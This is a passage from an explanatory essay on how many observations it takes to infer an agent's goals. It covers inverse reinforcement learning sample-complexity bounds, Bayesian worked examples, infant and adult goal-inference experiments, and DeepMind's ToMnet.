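The full theorem is much less favourable, because it includes two factors that this formula treats as constant. One is the margin, the amount by which the agent's action beats the next best one when the sizes of all rewards add up to 1. The number of samples grows with the inverse square of the margin. If the two actions are tied, no finite number is enough, because the slightest error in the estimated probabilities can break the tie the wrong way. The other factor is the chance of reaching any given state from the starting state in one step. With 100 states, at least one must have a chance of 1 in 100 or less, which multiplies the 60,000 by at least 100.

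In *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Komanduru and Honorio (2021) asked how few samples could be enough. They built a family of n problems with two actions each. The agent always takes the same action, which leads to every state with equal probability. The other action has slightly different transition probabilities in each problem, and each problem has its own reward function, which fits the agent's policy only in that problem. An observer who can't tell the problems apart will therefore often choose a reward that doesn't fit.

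Each step of a trajectory carries only a little information about which problem the trajectory came from. Komanduru and Honorio therefore conclude that any method will fail at least half the time if the trajectory has fewer than on the order of n log n steps, where n is the number of states. For 100 states, n log n is about 460, but with the constants from their proof the threshold is only 47 steps.

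The lower bound of 460 and the upper bound of 60,000 assume different margins, so the true requirement need not lie between them. The lower bound holds for problems whose margin shrinks as the number of states grows, to about 0.0007 for 100 states. For that margin, the upper bound is on the order of 120 billion. The gap is also large in small problems. Komanduru and Honorio ran simulations with 7 states, 7 actions and a margin of about 0.0032. For these problems, their formulas give a minimum of roughly 370 steps, while roughly 19 million samples are enough. All five methods they tested failed more than half the time near the minimum and began to improve only well above it.

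The bounds count only samples of the environment, which contain no information about what the agent wants. In the 2019 simulations, the trajectories didn't come from the agent, since the program chose a random action in each state to find out where it led. With a complete timetable, the observer could compute a suitable reward function from Ben's policy without watching any rides.

Metelli and colleagues set a harder task, which is to estimate the whole set of reward functions that fit the agent's policy. Every function in the true set must lie within ε of one in the estimated set, and the other way round. A sample is one query to a simulator. The observer chooses a state, an action and a time step, and receives one randomly drawn next state, along with the action that the agent takes in the chosen state. For S states, A actions and H time steps, they proved that the number of queries needed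 in the worst case is at least of order

H³ S A / ε² × (log(1/δ) + S)

For 20 time steps, rewards between −1 and 1, an error of at most 0.1 and a confidence of 99%, the formula gives 33 billion queries, but it omits constants. With them, the proven minimum is about 7 million. A simple method that samples every combination of state, action and time step equally often is proven to need at most about 3 trillion. If the transition probabilities are the same at every time step, H² replaces H³ and the minimum drops to about 700,000.

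The queries in the formula are used to learn the environment. There are S × A × H combinations of state, action and step to sample, and each can lead to any of S states, which is why S appears a second time. Halving the error takes four times as many queries. The other two factors of H appear because a small error in a transition probability matters more when many steps are still to come.

One case in the proof shows why the observer has to know the environment so precisely. Suppose all lines from a stop are equally likely to end at the beach or at the gasworks, except for one that reaches the beach slightly more often. Ben never takes that line. This rules out the explanation that he loves the beach and doesn't care which bus he rides, but an observer who hasn't noticed the difference between the lines will keep that explanation in the set. The observer therefore has to ride every line often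 enough to detect a tiny difference, even though Ben rides only one.

Earlier bounds for this approach were lower because the task was easier. Metelli and colleagues (2021) compared the estimated set with a single reference reward instead of the whole true set, so their bound has only one factor of S. Lindner and colleagues (2022) also studied the easier task, but with an observer who has to travel through the environment and can't choose freely which states to query. Their bound is of order H⁵ S A / ε².

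### When the observer knows the environment

An observer who has the timetable only has to find out what Ben does and interpret it. If an agent never makes mistakes and always takes the same action in a given state, seeing it act once in each state reveals its whole policy. In the town, this takes 100 observations.

In an appendix, Metelli and colleagues calculate how many extra queries it takes to learn the agent's policy as well as the environment. If the agent's choices involve no chance but may differ at each of the 20 time steps, it takes one query per state and time step, or 2,000 in total. If the agent chooses partly by chance, but takes each action it uses at least 10% of the time, it takes at most about 480,000 queries. That is less than a millionth of the 3 trillion that the same method may need for the environment.

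The number of extra observations doesn't depend on ε. Since the agent is optimal, any action it takes is one of the best, so the observer only needs to know whether the agent takes an action, not how often. If the agent takes an action 10% of the time, 44 observations give a 99% chance of seeing it at least once.

An observer who has only recordings can't choose which states to see and must wait until the agent happens to pass through each one. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) calculates how many recordings this takes. If the expert visits S states, and the rarest of them occurs in a fraction p of trajectories, then log(S/δ)/p recordings are enough to see them all, where δ is the accepted probability of missing at least one. With 100 states, p at 5% and δ at 5%, this comes to about 150. Doubling the number of states adds only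 14 recordings, but if the rarest state occurs in one trajectory in a thousand, the observer needs 7,600. Rare states therefore increase the number of recordings needed much more than a large number of states does. This matters for human values because many of the choices that reveal most about a person, such as whether to report a friend's crime, come up at most once in a lifetime.

If a few features describe the reward, the number of observations needed may not depend on the number of states. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour consider an agent that follows a form of the Boltzmann rule in a known environment, which may have infinitely many states. The reward is a weighted sum of d features. They prove that the error falls in proportion to d/n, where n is the number of whole trajectories observed, so cutting the error to a tenth takes ten times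 as many trajectories. Earlier theorems guaranteed only a rate of 1/√n, at which the same improvement could take a hundred times as many. In deterministic environments, no method can improve on the new rate by more than a logarithmic factor.

The error in this theorem measures how easily an observer could tell the estimated reward function from the true one by seeing more behaviour. In a deterministic environment with d features and n trajectories, the error averages about d/(2n) once n is large. With 10 features and 100 trajectories it is 0.05, so another trajectory would typically shift the odds between the two reward functions by only 5%. If each of the 400 combinations of state and action had its own weight, the same accuracy could take up to 4,000 trajectories.

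A small error of this kind guarantees good predictions of behaviour under the same conditions, but it constrains weights less when they rarely affect what the agent does. If Ben almost never has to choose between a fast bus and a quiet one, the observer can predict his trips well and still be far off about the weight he gives to quiet. The theorem also gives no general reason to prefer IRL to copying the agent's policy, because Foster and colleagues (2024) proved the same rate for copying when d features are enough to describe the policy. IRL needs less data only if the agent's goals are simpler to describe than its policy.

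### Imperfect agents and well-chosen questions

Observing each state once is not enough if the agent makes mistakes. Two lines of work deal with such agents. One estimates the whole set of rewards that fit the behaviour, as in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026). The other assumes that the mistakes follow a known pattern, usually Boltzmann rationality.

Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, follow the second line. Their observer knows the environment and the agent's β, starts with a prior over reward functions, and may choose the state in which to watch the agent next. The aim is a policy that loses at most ε compared with the best one, with probability at least 1 − δ. They bound the number of queries as follows:

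1. As long as no policy meets the target, there is at least one state in which the best action is still seriously in doubt.
2. Watching the agent in that state provides at least a certain minimum of information, because the possible reward functions lead to different choices there.
3. The observer's uncertainty at the start is finite. Dividing it by the minimum information per query gives an upper limit on the average number of queries.

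For 100 states, 4 actions and a δ of 0.1, this limit is more than 2 billion. Yet when the researchers tried their approach on simulated 10 × 10 grids with random rewards, about 50 queries were enough for an ε and a δ of 0.1. The experiment was easier than the worst case. The agent was fairly reliable, with β at 4, and it always started from one of two places, which meant that many of the 100 states hardly mattered. The method that did best also gave more weight to states the policy would often visit, which the theorem doesn't cover.

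Even fewer observations were enough when there was less to learn. In another grid, the observer knew everything except the penalties for mud, water and lava, and found an optimal policy within 10 trajectories in all 16 runs. The grid also had a jail that the agent could never leave. An older method, which observes the agent wherever its actions are hardest to predict, kept selecting the jail and learned nothing. All actions in the jail are equally good, so the agent picks among them at random, and its choices reveal nothing about its goals.

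An observer may also be able to choose which environment to watch the agent in. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies this idea to a set of possible environments. The learned reward transfers to all of them at a rate that doesn't depend on how many there are, and the paper extends the guarantee to environments outside the set.

| Result | What the observer estimates | One observation | Known in advance | Number for 100 states and 4 actions |
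|---|---|---|---|---|
| Komanduru and Honorio, upper bound | A reward function that fits the policy | The outcome of one action | The agent's policy | Order of 60,000, and far more if the margin is small |
| Komanduru and Honorio, lower bound | The same | One step of a trajectory | The agent's policy | Order of 460 (proof uses 2 actions) |
| Metelli and colleagues | All reward functions that fit | One simulator query | The agent's policy | Order of 33 billion (20 time steps, ε = 0.1, δ = 1%) |
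| *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* | The weights of 10 features | One whole trajectory | The environment and the features | About 100 for an error of 0.05 |
| Bajgar and colleagues | A policy that is nearly the best | The agent's action in a chosen state | The environment, β and a prior | At most a few billion or more in theory, about 50 in one experiment |

### How a prior changes the number of choices

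An observer needs the fewest observations when it is considering only a few possible goals. Suppose the observer knows that Ben prefers either the beach or the café, and that the Q-value of the place he prefers is higher by 1 in either case. If β is 1, Ben goes to the place he prefers on 73% of Sundays and to the other on 27%.

A visit to the beach is therefore 0.73/0.27 ≈ 2.7 times as likely if he prefers the beach. This ratio is exactly e, the base of natural logarithms. By Bayes' rule, each visit to the beach multiplies the odds that he prefers it by e, and each visit to the café divides them by e:

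odds after = odds before × e^(visits to the beach − visits to the café)

If both preferences are equally likely at first, the odds that the person prefers the beach start at 1 to 1. Three visits to the beach in a row raise them to 20 to 1, a probability of just over 95%. If only one person in a thousand prefers the beach, the odds start at 1 to 999, and it takes ten visits in a row to pass 95%.

| Prior probability that Ben prefers the beach | After 1 visit | After 3 visits | After 7 visits | After 10 visits | Visits in a row to pass 95% |
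|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 73% | 95.3% | 99.9% | over 99.9% | 3 |
| 1 in 10 | 23% | 69% | 99.2% | over 99.9% | 6 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.3% | 2% | 52% | 95.7% | 10 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 0.1% | 2.2% | 17 |

The number of visits needed grows only with the logarithm of how unlikely the observer first thought the preference was. Going from one in a thousand to one in a million adds seven visits. A rough prior is therefore enough, since an error by a factor of 2.7 changes the number of visits by only about one. But no number of visits can raise a prior of zero. If Ben goes to the beach to meet a friend and the observer has never considered this, the observer will become more and more certain of a false explanation.

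Real sequences are rarely so consistent. Even if Ben prefers the beach, he has only a 39% chance of going there three Sundays in a row, and each visit to the café cancels the evidence from one visit to the beach. Starting from even odds, it takes about 6 Sundays on average for the probability of one of the two preferences to pass 95%. If only one person in a thousand prefers the beach and Ben is that person, it takes about 22.

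The number of visits needed also depends heavily on how reliable Ben is. At β = 4, each visit multiplies the odds by 55, so one visit is enough from even odds and three are enough from one in a thousand. At β = 0.1, it takes 30 visits in a row from even odds and 99 from one in a thousand.

### Why three choices can be enough when a theorem allows for billions

The small numbers are consistent with the large ones because this observer has much less left to learn. It knows where the beach path leads, so it needs no environment data. It knows β and has narrowed Ben's possible preferences down to two, perhaps after studying many other people. It also sees him choose between options that the two preferences rank differently. Watching him at a bus stop would reveal nothing about which preference he has if he would take the same line with the same probability under both.

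The theorem by Bajgar and colleagues lets us compare the two cases with the same calculation. Two equally likely goals amount to 0.69 nats of uncertainty, a nat being a unit from information theory. Until the probability of one goal passes 95%, each Sunday provides at least 0.048 nats of information on average. Dividing 0.69 by 0.048 gives an upper limit of about 15 Sundays, compared with the actual average of 6.

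For 100 states and 4 actions, the theorem allows for up to 1,318 nats of uncertainty, about 1,900 times as much as in the example with Ben. The reduction it guarantees per query is less than a millionth of a nat, because the agent may be watched in a problem where the remaining reward functions lead to almost the same behaviour. The limit reaches 2 billion because the guarantee has to hold for the least favourable prior and environment, while Ben's example has one particular prior and one very informative choice.

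A large number of possible goals doesn't necessarily make the agent's goal hard to infer. When an agent chooses between two options and picks the better one 73% of the time, each choice provides at most 0.11 nats of information about its goal. Identifying one of 100 equally likely goals therefore takes at least about 40 such choices on average, and identifying one of a million takes at least about 125. An observer can come close to these numbers only if they keep finding choices that divide the remaining goals about equally, and if the agent's goal stays the same in every situation.

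## Experiments with infants, children and adults

An observer who has narrowed an agent's possible goals to a few can identify the right one from a handful of informative choices. People seem to start with a similarly short list. In the laboratory, babies learn what a stranger is reaching for from at most 14 reaches. After watching a student walk across a campus once, adults infer what he wants for lunch and what he wrongly expected to find. These counts include only observations of the individual, not what the observers had learned about people before the experiment.

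### What babies assume about a reach

Babies can't say what they think somebody wants, so researchers time how long babies look at events. They show a baby similar events until she loses interest, then change something. If she looks longer at one change than at another, they conclude that the first change departs further from what she expected.

In 1998, the psychologist Amanda Woodward used this method with babies aged 6 and 9 months. The babies watched a person reach repeatedly for one of two toys, for example a bear on the left rather than a ball on the right. Then the toys swapped places. The babies looked longer when the person reached for the ball in the old place than when she reached for the bear in its new place. Psychologists took this as evidence that babies of this age see a reach as directed at a particular object.

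The reaches alone could not have taught the babies that the goal was to touch the bear rather than something on the left. The bear had always been on the left, so both goals predicted every reach equally well. By Bayes' rule, such evidence does not change the odds between the two goals, however many reaches the babies see. The babies must already have assumed that the object was the more likely goal, so Woodward's experiment measured their prior.

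Three-month-olds, who can't yet grasp objects, looked equally long at both events. In *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches*, Woo, Liu and Spelke (2023) suspected that these babies already know that reaches have goals but don't yet assume that the goals are objects. They tested this in five preregistered experiments. Each 3-month-old saw at most 14 reaches before the test. The toys changed colour and a bell rang when the actor touched them.

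| What the actor did before the test | Babies | Average look when he touched a different toy | Average look when he touched a different place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached for one toy in one place | 20 | 22.0 s | 22.0 s |
| Reached for one toy in two places | 24 | 13.2 s | 9.5 s |
| Reached to one place for two toys | 24 | 7.3 s | 13.2 s |
| The same, but from another seat, so that his arm took a new path at the test | 24 | 9.3 s | 15.0 s |
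| Let the back of his hand fall on one toy in two places, while looking away | 24 | 11.4 s | 11.6 s |

The babies learned whichever goal the actor's reaches supported. When he followed one toy to two places, they expected him to keep following it, and when he kept returning to one place, they expected him to return there. In the first experiment the reaches fitted both goals, and the babies showed no preference. In the last one the hand fell passively, and they didn't treat the toy as a goal even though it lit up as before. This counts against the explanation that they had just remembered which toy changes colour. Looking times are longer in the first row because those babies came to the laboratory, while the others watched on a screen at home during the pandemic.

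Looking times show that a baby noticed a difference, but not how sure she was of the actor's goal or whether she thought about goals at all. They also vary widely between babies. In the second experiment, the standard deviation was larger than the average looking time.

Babies also consider what the actor could have chosen. Woo and colleagues report that 6-month-olds who see a person reach for one toy while she is unaware of a second don't expect her to keep choosing the first once she can see both. This is statistically sound, since a person who knows of only one option reveals no preference by taking it.

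### Measuring a desire by its price

Around the same time as Woodward's study, György Gergely, Gergely Csibra and their colleagues tested whether babies expect agents to save effort. In their animations, a ball jumps over a barrier to get to another ball. The barrier then disappears, and the first ball either moves straight to the other or jumps as before. Babies look longer at the jump, which is now pointless. According to Baker and colleagues, babies of 6 to 12 months can use this expectation to infer any one of the environment, the action and the goal from the other two.

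Infants' expectation that people will act efficiently is surprisingly strong. The review *Infants' Understanding of Object-Directed Action* describes a study in which 6- to 8-month-olds watched a person get an object from behind others, and looked longer when she needlessly moved the other objects first than when her arm snaked around them in a way no human arm can.

Liu and Elizabeth Spelke tested whether 6-month-old babies expect agents to save effort or have only learned that agents go around obstacles. *Nature and origins of intuitive psychology in human infants* (Liu, 2020) describes their three experiments, each with 20 babies. The babies looked longer when a character leapt much higher than a low barrier required than when it just cleared the barrier, even if they had never seen that character pass a barrier before. They therefore needed no data about that particular character to expect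 it to save effort.

If agents save effort, the effort they will make for something shows how much they want it. *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions* (Liu, Ullman and colleagues, 2017) tested whether babies use this. A character jumped a low barrier but refused a medium one to reach a yellow figure, and jumped the medium barrier but refused a high one to reach a blue figure. It reached both figures equally often. In the test, there were no barriers, and the babies looked longer when the character chose yellow, which indicates that they expected it to choose blue.

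Suppose the three barriers take 1, 2 and 3 units of effort to jump. The character makes the 1-unit jump for yellow but refuses the 2-unit jump, so yellow is worth between 1 and 2 units of effort to it. It makes the 2-unit jump for blue but refuses the 3-unit jump, so blue is worth between 2 and 3. These four kinds of event are enough to rank the two figures if the observer knows how much effort each jump takes and the character doesn't make mistakes. The refusals matter as much as the jumps, because without them the character might want yellow just as much as blue and have had an easier path to it. Counting how often the character reached each figure would have given a tie.

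The result held when ramps of different steepness or gaps of different width replaced the barriers. Liu reports that the researchers also compared several computer models with these and earlier findings, and that only a model that weighs physical effort against value accounted for all of them. Models failed on some of the findings if they measured effort by path length, measured value by how often the agent chose a goal, or kept effort and value separate.

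Later studies tested how far this ability extends. *Dangerous Ground* (2022) looks at risk instead of effort and concludes that one-year-olds take into account the danger that an agent accepts. *Young Children's Understanding of Helping as Increasing Another Agent's Utility* (2025) tested whether infants see helping as an attempt to make another agent's task easier. The infants didn't distinguish a helper who made the task easier from one whose similar movements made no difference, although they did understand what the agent being helped was trying to do.

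Even much older children may overlook inefficiency when the action is harder to plan. In *Children do not distinguish efficient from inefficient actions during observation*, researchers recorded eye movements, pupil size and brain activity while adults and preschoolers watched people grasp a hammer to pound a peg. The adults distinguished efficient from inefficient grasps on every measure. The preschoolers, who also have trouble planning such actions themselves, did so on none. Children who are sensitive to effort at six months, when the action involves a barrier, may therefore take years to extend that sensitivity to tool use.

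### What a choice from a box reveals

Young children can infer preferences from statistics. In a 2010 experiment by Tamar Kushnir, Fei Xu and Henry Wellman, preschoolers and 20-month-olds watched a person take five toys of the same type out of a box. The children inferred that the person liked that type only when it was uncommon enough in the box that drawing five in a row was unlikely by chance.

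*The Child as Econometrician* (Lucas et al., 2014) showed that a standard economic model, in which people choose by the Boltzmann rule, predicts how children make such inferences. Suppose that one toy in five in a large box is a duck. A person with no preference would take five ducks in a row about once in 3,000 attempts. Now suppose that a person likes ducks enough to take them 20 times as often as other toys from an evenly mixed box. She would take five in a row from the box with one duck in five 40% of the time. Seeing five ducks taken therefore multiplies the odds that a person has this preference, rather than none, by about 1,260. If four toys in five are ducks, the same choices multiply the odds by only about 3, and if all the toys are ducks, the odds don't change. The children saw five actions in each case, but how much they could learn depended on whether they had seen the contents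 of the box, which are environment data.

Children must also work out how far one person's preferences apply to another. In an experiment by Betty Repacholi and Alison Gopnik, a researcher showed delight at raw broccoli and disgust at crackers, then held out her hand. Children of 14 months gave her crackers, which they preferred themselves, while children of 18 months gave her broccoli. Lucas and colleagues used their model to explain this change too. A Bayesian observer might well change in the same way. Assuming that everyone has the same tastes leaves fewer numbers to estimate, so it is sensible for a child who knows few people. Once she has seen enough people disagree, she has to learn each person's tastes separately, so more data about the population can increase how much data she needs about each individual.

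### A walk to the food trucks

Adults can give numerical judgments, which allow a much closer comparison with inverse planning. In their 2009 experiments, Baker and colleagues showed people animations of agents moving through simple mazes towards marked objects. Participants judged an agent's goal while it was moving, judged afterwards what its goal had been at an earlier moment, or predicted what it would do next. Their model penalises the agent for each step until it reaches its goal, and assumes that it usually takes the route with the smallest total penalty.

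Baker and colleagues tried several priors, including one that let the agent change its goal along the way and another that let it have subgoals. If the agent may change its goal at every step, only the latest step is evidence of its current goal, and inverse planning reduces to a simple rule about the direction of movement. They concluded that people's judgments were approximately rational and that people considered different kinds of goals in different situations.

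Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, dropped the earlier assumption that the agent knows its whole surroundings. Their animations show a hungry student on a campus where Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food trucks may turn up, but there are only two parking spots. From his office the student can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far spot. He walks past the Korean truck and around the building, sees the Lebanese truck, turns back and eats at the Korean truck.

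Participants concluded that he likes Mexican food best, Korean second and Lebanese least, and that he had expected to find the Mexican truck. No Mexican truck appears anywhere in the animation. The inference works as follows:

1. He walked past the Korean truck, which cost him extra steps. He must have hoped for something better.
2. When he found the Lebanese truck, he could have eaten there at once. He paid to walk back instead, so he prefers Korean food.
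3. What he had hoped for was therefore neither Korean nor Lebanese, which leaves the Mexican truck.

An observer can tell less from the walk about how strongly he wanted a Mexican lunch or expected to find one. Suppose a Korean lunch is worth 5 to him and a Mexican one 9, and walking around the building subtracts 1 each way. Compared with stopping at the Korean truck, he is 3 better off if he finds the Mexican truck and 2 worse off if he has to come back. The walk is worthwhile if he thinks the chance of finding the Mexican truck is above 40%. If a Mexican lunch is worth 13, a chance above 22% is enough. A strong desire with a weak expectation can produce the same path as a weaker desire with a stronger expectation, so an observer has to infer the two together.

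The model assumes that the student sees whatever is in his line of sight, so his path determines what he saw. It also assumes that he updates his beliefs by Bayes' rule and is Boltzmann-rational. The model starts from a nearly even prior over many combinations of desires and beliefs, and uses inverse planning to find which combinations best explain the observed path.

In the first experiment, 16 people from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology rated desires and beliefs in many such scenes. In the second, 176 people recruited online were told that an agent preferred Afghani food to Burmese and Burmese to Colombian, and that the Afghani and Burmese carts might be closed. They saw the agent's path but no carts, and judged where each cart was. In one case the agent looked at the northern spot, went to the western one and then returned north. It would do this only if the Afghani cart was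 in the west but closed, the Burmese cart was in the north and the Colombian cart was in the east. In any other arrangement it would have stopped earlier or gone on to look in the east. Participants overwhelmingly chose the correct arrangement, which shows that people who know what an agent wants can use its behaviour to infer facts about its environment.

The researchers compared the full model with three simpler ones. The table shows the correlation between each model's predictions and the average human judgment, where 1 is perfect and 0 is none.

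| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Locations of carts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Agent always knows where the trucks are | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs the agent nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Rules based on direction of movement, without mental states | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The second model can't explain why anyone would walk to a truck that isn't there. In the third, looking around the building takes no effort, so the student's decision to look is only weak evidence of what he expected. The rules based on movement matched the belief judgments about as well as the full model, but Baker and colleagues had to fit 10 weights to the human answers in the first experiment and 48 in the second. The full model used the same principles in both experiments.

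The correlation of 0.91 for desires is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 73 scenes fall into only seven types, such as "goes straight to the near truck" or "checks the far spot and comes back". Within a type, the model's predictions had no detectable relation to differences in people's answers about desires, so it had in effect predicted seven patterns of judgment correctly. For beliefs, it also predicted some of the differences within types. The researchers left out five further scenes in which no rational agent would have acted as the student did, so the comparison doesn't show how people interpret irrational behaviour.

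One walk was enough partly because the researchers had ruled out most alternative explanations. Participants knew that the student wanted lunch, that there were three trucks, and that he would not change his mind about food on the way. Without ties, there are only six ways to rank three trucks. A real student who walks past a truck may be on the phone, short of money or avoiding someone in the queue, and an observer who considered these possibilities would need to see much more of his behaviour.

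Agreement with the model also doesn't show that people are right about each other. The student was a triangle on a screen and had no real tastes against which to check participants' judgments. Baker and colleagues think that people may judge accurately in simple settings, such as moving through space to get food, because humans probably plan well there. They add that people may also assume rationality in settings where others don't plan well. In that case, a model could predict human judgments perfectly, but both the predictions and the judgments would be wrong about the person being judged.

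### Where the prior comes from

At 6 months, babies already expect agents to save effort and to reach for objects rather than places. They may learn this by acting themselves, since most babies begin to reach for things between 4 and 6 months, about when they start to understand reaching in others. Learning this way would fit simulation theory, in which people understand others by drawing on their own minds.

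Researchers have tested the idea by letting younger babies "grasp" objects early. They put Velcro mittens on 3-month-olds and give them toys that stick to the mittens. *The sticky mittens paradigm* (van den Berg and Gredebäck, 2020) reviews this work. In a 2005 study by Jessica Sommerville and colleagues, babies who first played with the mittens for 200 seconds looked longer in Woodward's task when the person reached for a different toy, while untrained babies didn't. Sarah Gerson and Woodward later replicated the result in groups of 24 and 30 babies, but training with one set of toys didn't help when the person reached for other toys. In experiments by Amy Skerry and colleagues, training with sticky mittens also led babies to expect efficient reaches, but training with mittens that didn't stick did not.

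If babies understand reaching because they have learned to reach, the training should also make them better at it. The evidence for this is weak. Van den Berg and Gredebäck found effects on how babies see other people's actions in six independent samples. They found only five independent studies of the babies' own reaching and grasping, and the three that reported improvements reported different ones. *A Pre-registered sticky mittens study* then tested Swedish infants at the start and end of two weeks. Their reaching improved, but the study found no difference between those who had trained, those who had watched and those who had done neither.

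The mittens may instead teach babies that touching a thing can move it. *Exploring infant action processing* likewise suggests that the benefit may come from conceptual, statistical or causal information instead of motor experience. Liu, Neon Brooks and Spelke tested this in 2019 with 152 untrained 3-month-olds. The babies saw a hand reach over a barrier and touch an object, which lit up. Once the barrier was gone, they looked longer if the hand still took the curved path than if it took a straight one. Babies who had instead seen the hand stop short and the object light up half a second later looked equally long at both paths. Liu interprets this to mean that babies who have never grasped anything understand that people act to cause things and that barriers constrain them, but aren't sure that reaching is such an action until they see its effect. Training may still add something, since the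 effects were larger in Skerry's trained babies than in these untrained ones.

*Knowing before doing* (Liu and Almeida, 2022) reanalysed the looking times of 650 babies from eight papers. The strongest influences were whether the action visibly changed something on contact and whether the baby had seen unambiguous evidence of the goal. In one analysis of Woodward's task, unambiguous evidence increased the difference in looking time by about 3.4 seconds, with a plausible range of 0.6 to 6.5. Mitten training increased it by about 1 second, with a range that included zero.

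This is only partly independent support for the results of Woo and colleagues. According to the sample sizes Liu and Almeida list, only 60 babies saw unambiguous evidence of a goal, 48 of them in two of Woo's experiments. When the analysis allowed more fully for similarities between experiments in the same paper, the range for every factor included zero, although this version fitted the data less well.

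Researchers agree that babies learn a great deal, but disagree about what babies must have before they can learn it. Some, who stress experience, think babies build up the idea of a goal from their own actions. Woo and colleagues object that this doesn't explain how babies come to understand their own goals if they at first experience only light, sound and movement. Babies also understand actions they have never performed, such as climbing a hill. Woo and colleagues think babies start with the abstract idea that people act for goals, and later learn that the goal of reaching is usually an object and the goal of walking is usually a place. That starting idea would provide at least one of the assumptions that, according to Armstrong and Mindermann, behaviour alone can't provide.

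The experiments don't show that the idea is innate, because they exclude experience of reaching but not of watching others reach. Van den Berg and Gredebäck note that Liu and her colleagues themselves consider it possible that babies learn about efficiency by observing people in their first months. A 3-month-old who has been awake for eight hours a day has had about 720 hours to observe people. If someone in view reached for something once a minute during half of that time, the baby has seen more than 20,000 reaches, over a thousand times as many as in the laboratory. The adults who judged the student's walk had decades of experience of seeing people look for lunch. Anyone who compares babies with neural networks, as the Baby Intuitions Benchmark does with tests adapted from infant research, would have to compare this prior experience with the networks' training data.

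## Neural networks that learn about agents from examples

A neural network starts with no experience of agents, so its designers know how many examples it has learned from, whereas nobody can count everything a baby has seen before she comes to the laboratory. The best-known network of this kind was trained on millions of examples. After that, it needed only one episode or a few single steps of an unfamiliar agent's behaviour to predict where that agent would go.

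### How ToMnet works

Researchers at DeepMind built ToMnet, the network in *Machine Theory of Mind*, to predict the behaviour of simulated agents in small mazes. Each maze is a grid of 11 × 11 squares with walls in random places and four coloured objects. At each step an agent moves up, down, left or right, or stays where it is. An episode normally ends when the agent reaches one of the objects. ToMnet has three parts:

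- The character net reads an agent's past episodes. In most of the experiments it turns each episode into a short list of numbers and adds the lists together. The total describes what this agent is like.
- The mental state net reads the current episode so far, along with the description from the character net, and summarises what the agent seems to be up to now.
- The prediction net combines both results with the present state of the maze. It gives the probability of each possible next step, the chance that the agent will end up at each object, and the squares it is likely to visit on the way.

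The researchers didn't decide in advance what the numbers should mean. During training, the network predicts an agent's behaviour, and a program compares the prediction with what the agent did and adjusts all three parts to reduce the error. This is a form of meta-learning, in which a system trains on many tasks so that it can learn a new one from little data. Here, each task is learning to predict one agent.

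During training, ToMnet stores what the agents have in common in its weights, which then stay fixed. It stores what distinguishes one agent from the others in a character description, which it computes from that agent's past episodes. The researchers compare the weights to a prior and the description to a posterior. If ToMnet has no past episodes of an agent, the description is all zeros and the network relies on its prior.

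### Agents without goals

The researchers first tested ToMnet on agents that move at random, because they could calculate the best possible predictions for these. Each agent chose among five actions with fixed probabilities that did not depend on its position. In one species, nearly every agent had a single favourite action, while in another, most agents used a mixture. The researchers trained a separate ToMnet on 1,000 agents from each species. Each network received 0 to 10 past episodes of an agent, each one step long, and predicted that agent's first step in a new maze.

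Bayes' rule gives the best answer. If an agent took an action m times in n observed steps, the probability that it will take the same action next is

(m + α) / (n + 5α)

where α describes the species. It is 0.01 for the species with fixed habits and 3 for the species with mixed ones. For an agent that has taken the same action every time so far, the formula gives these probabilities:

| Observed steps | Species with fixed habits | Species with mixed habits |
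|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 96% | 25% |
| 5 | 99% | 40% |
| 10 | over 99% | 52% |

ToMnet's predictions came close to the formula, although the researchers had not given it the formula or α. An observer needs little more than one step to predict an agent with fixed habits, but still has a lot of doubt about an agent with mixed habits after ten. The number of observations needed for each agent therefore depends on how the population varies, which ToMnet had learned from other agents. Its predictions were worse when the researchers trained it on one species and tested it on another. When they trained it on both, its predictions allowed for either kind.

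### Agents with goals

The next agents each had one strongly preferred object and took the best route to it, paying a small penalty for every step. After one complete past episode, ToMnet's predictions for a new maze broadly matched what the agent did. In a harder version, ToMnet received 0 to 10 single steps, each from a different maze, and its predictions improved with each additional step. It did better than chance even with none, because some behaviour is the same for every agent. If walls leave only one object within reach, for example, any agent will take it to avoid further penalties.

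The researchers then made the penalty for each step 50 times as large for a fifth of the agents, so these agents usually went to the nearest object. When an agent made a long detour to an object, ToMnet predicted that it would go to the same object again from anywhere in a new maze. When an agent took the nearest object, ToMnet predicted only that it would probably take a nearby one again. This difference is sensible because an agent with a favourite object takes the nearest one in about a quarter of mazes, while an agent that avoids effort always does. One short trip therefore raises the probability that an agent avoids effort from 20% to about 50%, and one long detour practically rules it out. Babies draw similar conclusions from how much effort an agent will make.

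These agents planned perfectly and saw the whole maze. For a more realistic test, the researchers used neural networks trained by reinforcement learning to collect a star and then go to a preferred object. Some could see only the 5 × 5 squares around them, and others were blind. ToMnet trained on 120 of these agents, with four past episodes of each, and the researchers tested it on 120 new ones. Each group was less varied than 120 separately trained networks would be, because the researchers had trained only 30 and made four agents from each by switching the colours it saw, so that a network that liked blue objects became one that liked pink.

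The researchers measured how much past episodes and the current episode each helped ToMnet predict a new agent's next step. With neither, ToMnet gave the actual next step a typical probability of 33%. Past episodes alone raised this to 42%, the current episode alone to 38%, and both together to 48%. (These are geometric means calculated from the reported losses.) Past episodes from a different agent made the predictions worse, and the figure fell to 18%, below the 20% expected from guessing among five actions.

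ToMnet performed almost as well on new agents as on those it was trained on. It also separated agents that could see but had no memory into two groups, one that followed walls clockwise and another that followed them anticlockwise. ToMnet's designers hadn't known about this difference.

Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues (2021) point out in *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* that ToMnet's training and test episodes came from the same distribution, so the results don't show whether it had learned general principles about agents or only the regularities of these particular mazes.

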